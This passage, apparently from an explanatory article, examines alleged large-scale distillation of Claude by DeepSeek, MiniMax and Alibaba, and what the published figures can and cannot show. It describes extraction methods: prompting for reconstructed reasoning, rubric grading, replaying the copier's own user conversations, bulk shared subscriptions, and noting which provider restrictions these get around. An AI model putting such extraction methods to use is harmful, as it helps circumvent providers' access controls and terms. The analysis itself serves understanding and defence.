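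Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with "high confidence" using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. This is detailed evidence about who sent the requests, though Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records and competes with the companies it accuses.

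### What the copiers collected

Claude's API returns no log-probabilities, so these companies could have taken only text from Claude. Some of that text was more useful than ordinary answers. Several of the alleged techniques match methods that researchers have tested openly.

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Claude writes this reasoning to fit an answer it already has, so it isn't a sample of Claude's hidden reasoning. It may still be good training material, since Yu and colleagues' student models learned almost as much from incorrect answers as from correct ones.

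DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which resembles Hong and colleagues' method. Hong and colleagues used about 220,000 requests to train a 4-billion-parameter student on mathematics. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are of the same order of magnitude, although they covered several purposes and a far larger model would probably need more.

Some companies reportedly took conversations between their own models and users and fed them into Claude. This gives the copier Claude's response in situations that the student reaches, which is part of the benefit of on-policy distillation. Anthropic's ban on partial answers doesn't prevent this practice, because an ordinary request to a chatbot includes the earlier replies in the conversation. However, the copier gets only a new reply, not a grade for each token the student wrote.

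The copiers also seem to have found the lowest level of access worth paying for. The agencies report that the copiers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Copiers can also buy a third party's saved conversations to use as training text, although they then can't choose the prompts. Martindale describes this trade as harder to stop than direct attacks.

### How much the text helped

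These cases suggest that well-funded companies considered text from a rival's model worth a great deal of trouble. It's unclear how well it let them copy that model, because the accused companies haven't published how they used the text.

MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges with Claude are 16 times the number of samples in DeepSeek's R1 training set, and Alibaba's alleged 151 million are almost 190 times the number. The comparison is rough, because one programming task by an AI agent can take dozens of exchanges. Even at 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would contain only about 1% as many tokens as the largest Gemma 3 model's pretraining data. Text from Claude could therefore have taught Alibaba's models new skills late in training, but they must have learned most of their general knowledge from other sources.

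The published figures therefore can't support the agencies' use of the word "core." Anthropic says only that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and uses this to argue for restricting chip exports to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole. To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the rival's text and once without it. Only the accused companies can do that, and none has published the result.

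Some American officials doubt that distilled models fully reproduce the originals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April memo that distilled products could cost far less and seem to match the originals on some benchmarks, according to ASIS International. DeepSeek's own student models fit that description, scoring high on mathematics but much lower on open-ended requests.

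GPT and Gemini are less clean tests of distillation from text alone than Claude is. Some of their models returned top-k log-probabilities during the period the agencies describe, so copiers may have collected those as well.

A developer that starts by training on a rival's text can also distil from probabilities later. It can train its own large model on the rival's answers, improve that model with reinforcement learning, and then use its logits to train other models. This would allow token-by-token grading, which takes little compute and which closed APIs prevent. But the probabilities would come from the copy, so those models would also learn the copy's mistakes in imitating the original.
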